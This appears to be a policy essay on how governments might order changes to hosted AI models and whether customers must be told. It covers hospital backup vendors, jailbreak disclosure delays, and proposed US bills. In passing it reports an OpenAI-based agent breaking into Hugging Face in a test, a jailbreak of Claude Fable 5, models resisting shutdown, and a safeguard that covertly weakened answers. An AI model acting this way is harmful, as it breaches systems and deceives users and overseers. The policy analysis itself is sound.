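The discharge letters justify a second vendor. A changed model that left out drug allergies could harm patients, though a doctor reads every letter, and doctors could write the letters by hand for a few days. The records are long and messy, so the hospital wants a leading closed model, probably an American one. It could keep a European vendor's model ready as a backup and send 50 records a month to both models. At ten minutes a letter, comparing the drafts would take a doctor about eight hours a month. If the Commission's proposal becomes law, the Dutch government might require a level of assurance for hospitals that rules out the American vendor's cloud. The hospital would then have to make the European model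 its main one and the American model its backup.

A quiet change to the model that flags sepsis is more dangerous than a shutdown, because staff would go back to their checklist after a shutdown but wouldn't notice a missing flag. The task is also narrow enough that the hospital can test a small open-weight model on data from past patients. If the model does well, the hospital should run a frozen copy on its own machines and perhaps share the technical staff with other hospitals.

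If a hosted model does better than the hospital's own copy, the hospital can run both and alert the nurses when either one flags a patient. If the copy catches 85 of every 100 cases and the hosted model catches 92, together they catch at least 92. If the vendor then has to alter its model and it catches only 60, the two together still catch at least 85. Nurses would get more false alarms and might start to ignore alerts, so the hospital should test the combination before relying on it. Staff should also review the patients whom only one model flags. If the hosted model starts missing patients that the copy still catches, the hospital has a reason to investigate the vendor.

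## Who should be able to order a change, and who must be told

A hospital whose hosted model starts missing sepsis cases can question its vendor, but only legislators can decide whether a government may order a vendor to change a model and whether anybody has to tell the hospital. There are good arguments for giving governments this power and for telling customers when a government uses it, but the two sometimes conflict.

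### The case for a power to compel a fix

1. People may discover after a model's release that it can do serious harm.
2. The vendor may refuse to fix it, or take too long.
3. Some of the possible harms, such as a biological attack, are too great to leave to lawsuits afterwards.
4. A public authority therefore needs the power to make the vendor act.

A released model could plausibly prove dangerous. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed in July that an autonomous agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. But that agent was in an internal test and used an unreleased model. Amazon's jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 involved a product on sale, though Anthropic considered the jailbreak minor.

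Vendors usually have good reasons to fix a dangerous product, but withdrawing one costs them money. In September the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord on AI regulation with President Trump. It is voluntary and relies largely on measures such as internal and external audits, according to the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). The argument for government orders holds even if only an occasional vendor won't act, and a voluntary accord is weakest against such a vendor.

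The premises support letting officials end a danger, but they don't show that officials should choose the fix. It might be enough to let them suspend the model, since the vendor could then design its own repair to get the model back on sale. But a suspension can be worse for customers than a narrow change. Legion, the litigation technology company that sued over the Fable 5 shutdown, would presumably have preferred a new classifier on 12 June to nearly three weeks without the model.

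The argument also does not justify changing a model's political answers, because a slanted answer about tax policy is not the kind of harm in the third premise.

### The case for telling customers

1. An organisation that uses a model to make decisions answers for those decisions to claimants, patients, regulators and courts.
2. It can do so responsibly only if the model still behaves much as it did in testing.
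3. If somebody alters the model secretly, the organisation may go on relying on test results that no longer apply.
4. Somebody must therefore tell it about the change.

Customers should be told about any change that could affect their decisions, whoever wanted it. An insurer, for example, needs to know that its model has started refusing to help with letters about war damage, even if no official was involved. Vendors routinely alter their models without telling anyone, and customers put up with it, but that is not a good reason to withhold notice when a government orders the change.

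A government's involvement adds another reason to disclose the change, because voters and courts can't restrain a power they don't know officials are using. The public therefore needs to know who demanded the change and under what law, while customers mostly need to know what changed.

Customers should test models themselves, but testing doesn't replace notice from the vendor. A change that appears only under certain conditions can escape even a careful tester, and a small clinic may not be able to afford staff to do the testing. It also takes less work for one vendor to announce a change than for thousands of customers to look for it.

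### When disclosure would help attackers

The two arguments conflict when announcing a fix would reveal the danger. Suppose a government learns that a certain style of prompt makes a model explain how to disable a power station's controls, and orders the vendor to block the answer. If the vendor describes the prompt to its customers, attackers can try it on other companies' models.

Security researchers have long dealt with this problem by delaying publication of the details. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in software, normally gives the maker 90 days' notice before publishing a flaw. In 2025 it began a trial of announcing which company and product a report concerned within about a week of making the report, while still withholding the technical details.

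A similar split would settle most conflicts over AI models. The vendor could announce immediately that the model now refuses some questions about industrial controls, and publish the prompt later. Customers can test for extra refusals without knowing the prompt. Anthropic did much the same in June, when it announced Fable 5's new classifier without publishing Amazon's prompts.

The delay could often be shorter than for ordinary software, because a vendor can fix a hosted model for everyone at once, whereas people may take months to install an update. The main reason to wait is that other vendors need time to check their own models.

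A scale that Anthropic is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others could help set the length of the delay. *Redeploying Fable 5* proposes scoring a jailbreak on how much ability it adds, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort an attack takes, and how easy the technique is to obtain. If the technique is already widely available, secrecy protects nobody and the delay should be short. The first three scores could help officials decide whether to demand a fix at all. Anthropic notes that governments have no agreed standard for this.

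Delayed notice works less well if the government wants the model to give worse answers instead of refusing. It might want to mislead people asking about a dangerous virus, and even a vague announcement would warn them. But a vaccine laboratory could get the same answers and act on them. If the model refused, the laboratory could at least look elsewhere. A sensible rule would let the government keep the reasons for a refusal secret for a while, but never let it order answers that are wrong or weakened without any sign to the user.

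### Who should set the limits

Hegseth and other officials who objected to Anthropic's usage policy had a serious argument. Congress and the courts decide what the military may do, and voters can remove the people in charge. A company that forbids something the law allows has made public policy without a vote. If every vendor set its own limits, an officer might have to follow different rules for each product. Other leading AI companies had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work by late February, according to Rozenshtein.

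This argument is strongest where Congress has set limits. If the law doesn't address a new kind of surveillance, "lawful" may mean little more than "not yet prohibited." The argument also concerns the government's own use of a model, so it doesn't justify changing the model a hospital uses.

Rozenshtein therefore wants Congress to write the rules for military AI. He thinks that if Congress had legislated on autonomous weapons and surveillance, Anthropic would have been far more comfortable selling to the military, and Hegseth would never have threatened to use the Defense Production Act. He also points out that such a threat can change a company's behaviour even if the government would lose in court. A clear law would take away some of the leverage that officials get from a vague one.

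Congress is slow, and the Associated Press expects legislation to be hard to pass even though Democrats will control Congress next year and some Republicans are also sceptical of the industry. One reason is that Trump has opposed anything that could hinder AI companies.

Anthropic supports giving the government power to block dangerous models. On 10 June, two days before the export directive, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for this in an essay, and the company published a detailed proposal. Under the proposal (Anthropic, 2026), an agency could fine a developer, stop it from releasing further models or, in extreme cases, make it restrict models already in use. The agency could act only on listed failures, such as a missing evaluation or an evaluation that found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards.

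Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of using strict rules to lock in its own dominance. The framework partly addresses this by applying only to developers that train very large models and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research. It could still entrench the few companies above those thresholds, because they could afford the evaluators, while a new competitor approaching that size might not be able to.

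Two groups that defend free speech worry more about how officials would use such powers. *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that the government's power to sanction AI companies has few clear limits, which endangers constitutionally protected expression. *AI Regulation Should Be Rational, Not Retaliatory* (Noble and McSherry, 2026), written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, calls the administration's approach to AI safety "haphazard at best" and, at worst, unconstitutional.

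Their concern should matter to customers too. An official who can threaten a vendor over safety can make the same threat because the vendor's chatbot criticised the president. A nervous vendor might soften the chatbot's answers before anyone asked, and customers would then have no order to discover. This is a good reason to define a safety power narrowly, but a weaker reason to have none, because the threats of 2026 relied on laws Congress had written for other purposes.

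### Four tests for a demand

The Global Network Initiative advises companies to assess whether a government's demand is legal, legitimate, necessary and proportionate. Roughly, the demand should have a clear law behind it and a proper aim, and the measure should be needed for that aim and do no more harm than the aim justifies.

The June export directive did badly on these tests. Its aim was proper, but its legal basis and necessity were doubtful, and its ban on every foreigner was far broader than the danger justified. The organisation recommends making export controls as targeted as possible. An order to block only the reported technique would have met the tests much better.

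It also warns that restricting what goes into a model to limit what comes out is likely to have disproportionate and unintended effects. It says limits on outputs can be narrower, but should focus on illegal content. The experiments on emergent misalignment support the warning about training. A classifier is easier to describe to customers than a change to training, and easier to remove if an order turns out to be unjustified.

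The tests give a vendor reasons to resist a bad demand, but they don't override a legal ban on disclosure. The organisation asks companies to notify affected users "where permitted by local laws", so this would not help the customers of a British vendor that had received a secret notice.

### What the US proposals would do

Three detailed American proposals would let the government restrict a dangerous model, and none was law in early December. The longest is *The FRONTIER Act* (US House of Representatives, 2026), a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (US House of Representatives, 2026), by Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would give the government a blunter power. Lieu says the government needs "the clear authority and process to shut down rogue AI models" (Office of Rep.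 Ted Lieu, *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue*, 2026). In October Anthropic circulated its own draft bill, which Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* describes, based on a Politico report.

| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act | Anthropic's draft |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| When the government can act | Imminent risk of over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | After an incident, such as a model resisting shutdown or causing at least ten deaths | Much the same as the FRONTIER Act |
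| Who decides | The Commerce Secretary | The Homeland Security Secretary | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |
| Time limit | 45 days, then renewable periods of up to 90 | None stated | None in press accounts |
| Who learns of an order | Congress; the public, for final orders | Congress, operators and users | Not in press accounts |
| Protection for staff who report problems | No | No | Yes |

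The FRONTIER Act's legal threshold is high enough to rule out an order to make a model flatter the president. The Kill Switch Act's threshold is looser, because its definition of an incident includes a model pursuing, outside structured testing, any goal its developer or operator did not intend. Read literally, that could cover much ordinary misbehaviour, although the Secretary's response must be proportionate.

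The FRONTIER Act refers to suspensions and restrictions, but it could also be used to compel a modification. The Secretary may restrict a model according to whether it has "specified safeguards", so the Secretary could forbid a vendor to serve a model without a particular classifier, with a penalty of up to $10 million a day. The restriction could also apply only to certain people or uses, so different customers could get different models.

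The bill would be the only authority under which any federal official, including the president, could restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. This would prevent some improvised uses of older laws, but officials could still give a different reason for a restriction. A future commerce secretary could argue that an export control aimed at foreign military intelligence, like the one in June, fell outside the bill.

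Under the FRONTIER Act, no court could review a provisional order until the Commerce Secretary had made it final, unless the developer claimed that the law itself was unconstitutional. The developer could get a hearing within the Commerce Department, where the Secretary would have to justify the order. A provisional order could last 45 days and the Fable 5 control lasted 18, so the whole dispute could have ended before a court could review the order. The bill would still have improved on the government's handling of Fable 5 in June, because the Secretary would have had to state the basis for the order and the conditions for lifting it, and normally to give Anthropic a chance to fix the problem first.

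Anthropic's draft would put a judge in charge from the start, which is safer against abuse but slower in an emergency. Its June framework suggests a compromise in which the agency could act provisionally against an imminent danger, but the restriction would end after a set period unless a court upheld it.

Even a judge might hear only from the government and a vendor eager to settle, so somebody should speak for the customers. The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court already appoints outside lawyers to argue for privacy in some cases, and a court reviewing an order to change a model could do the same for the people who rely on that model.

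An expiry date on a government order works better for a suspension than for a modification. A suspended model comes back when the order lapses, but a classifier the vendor added to comply isn't automatically removed. The vendor might keep it out of caution, or because removing it would take work. Legislators could require the vendor to tell customers, when the order lapses, whether the change is still in place.

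The FRONTIER Act requires the Secretary to publish final orders, redacted if necessary, and to report to congressional committees twice a year. It doesn't require the Secretary to publish provisional orders. A larger gap is that if the Secretary warns a vendor and the vendor changes the model before any order exists, there is no order to publish or report. A cooperative vendor is most likely to respond this way, so a useful public count would include warnings that led to a change.

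US companies can already publish how many national security demands for user data they receive, but only in broad ranges such as 0 to 499. Model orders would probably be rare, so ranges that wide would be useless for them. Even with an exact count, the insurer would not know whether its own model had changed.

**Notice to customers.** Only the Kill Switch Act requires a vendor to notify customers. Where practicable, the vendor must tell every operator and user about the order and how it might affect them. The FRONTIER Act's section on emergency orders neither requires nor forbids such notice. Adding the duty would be simple, and it could let the vendor briefly delay disclosing details that would help an attacker.

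Lieu wants Congress to pass his bill before the current session ends. Broadband Breakfast reports that the bill was still in the Homeland Security Committee in late November.

**Protection for staff.** If the government and the vendor both want to keep a change secret, an engineer may be the only person who can reveal it. The June draft that led to the FRONTIER Act included whistleblower protections, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of the later bill lists none.

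Whistleblower protections in AI bills usually cover reports of safety risks or broken safety rules, and the bills often direct those reports to the government. An engineer who believes officials have ordered a political slant in a model would need to be able to report it elsewhere, such as to a congressional committee or an independent inspector. The law could let the engineer report a secret order there without letting anyone publish it.

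### Whether today's AI laws require disclosure

Neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act requires a developer to disclose that a government asked for a change to a model. SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to publish a report when they release a new or substantially modified model, and to report critical safety incidents to the state. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and is similar, with incident reports due within 72 hours.

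A new classifier might not count as a substantial modification, and a change the developer makes to satisfy an official is not tampering by an intruder. SB 53 also lets developers redact reports for national security or to comply with federal law, so even if a government-ordered change did trigger a report, California customers might learn that the model had changed but not why.

The EU AI Act is closer to what a customer needs. Vendors of general-purpose models must keep documentation up to date for companies that build the models into their own AI systems, so that those companies understand what the models can and can't do. An insurer that has built claims software around a model may be entitled to this documentation. If an ordered change significantly altered the model's abilities or limits, the vendor should update the documentation. But the vendor doesn't have to identify the government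 behind the change, and might not consider a mild slant in the answers important enough to include.

The FRONTIER Act would require a similar federal report on substantial modifications, and the Commerce Department would define which changes qualify. Vendors could redact for national security, but they would have to describe the type of redaction and justify it. They also could not knowingly give a false impression of a modification the report must cover, so it would be risky to describe an ordered change as a routine reliability improvement.

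As introduced, the bill would bar new state requirements that developers disclose information about catastrophic risks, which could block a state law on some ordered safety changes. In November Trahan published an outline that would instead keep state laws that are more protective. Anthropic's October draft would also override state rules on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress* says this contradicts the company's June statement that states should keep full authority "absent a strong federal law". But the June framework accepted limited federal override in return for a rigorous law, so the draft contradicts it only if the draft isn't strong. Charlie Bullock of LawAI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

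### Published behaviour documents as a standard

If vendors have no duty to disclose a change, outsiders can still compare a model's answers with what its vendor has published about how it should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec or Anthropic's constitution for Claude. If a government had a model altered before the insurer first tested it, the insurer's baseline would already include the change, but the model's answers might still conflict with the vendor's published principles.

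The hidden safeguard in Fable 5 is a good example. Under the constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026, Claude should be open about declining a task and should not pass off a deliberately weakened answer as its best work. Five months later, the company released the model with a safeguard designed to weaken some answers without the user's knowledge. An outsider could say this departed from the constitution's principle of honesty, even though the constitution sets rules for Claude's conduct and Anthropic applied the safeguard from outside the model.

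Political slant is harder to judge. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec barred its models from steering users towards an agenda of their own. A tester could ask a model for the best arguments on both sides of a tariff dispute and check whether it leaves one side out. But broad principles allow many answers, and reasonable people disagree about what balance requires. Models also fall short of these documents without any interference, so one biased answer is weak evidence of interference. A tester would need to ask many questions and know roughly how often the model failed before.

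The documents don't cover everything a vendor sells, either. Anthropic says its constitution applies to its general-access models and that some specialised models don't fully fit it. A customer should therefore ask which document, if any, applies to the model it is buying.

Vendors can also rewrite the documents, so a customer should save the version that was current when it recorded its baseline. A rewrite can be a useful warning. If a government made a vendor favour one side of a dispute, the vendor would have to change its public promise of balance, which a customer could notice, or knowingly leave a false promise in place, which might expose it to a claim of deception.
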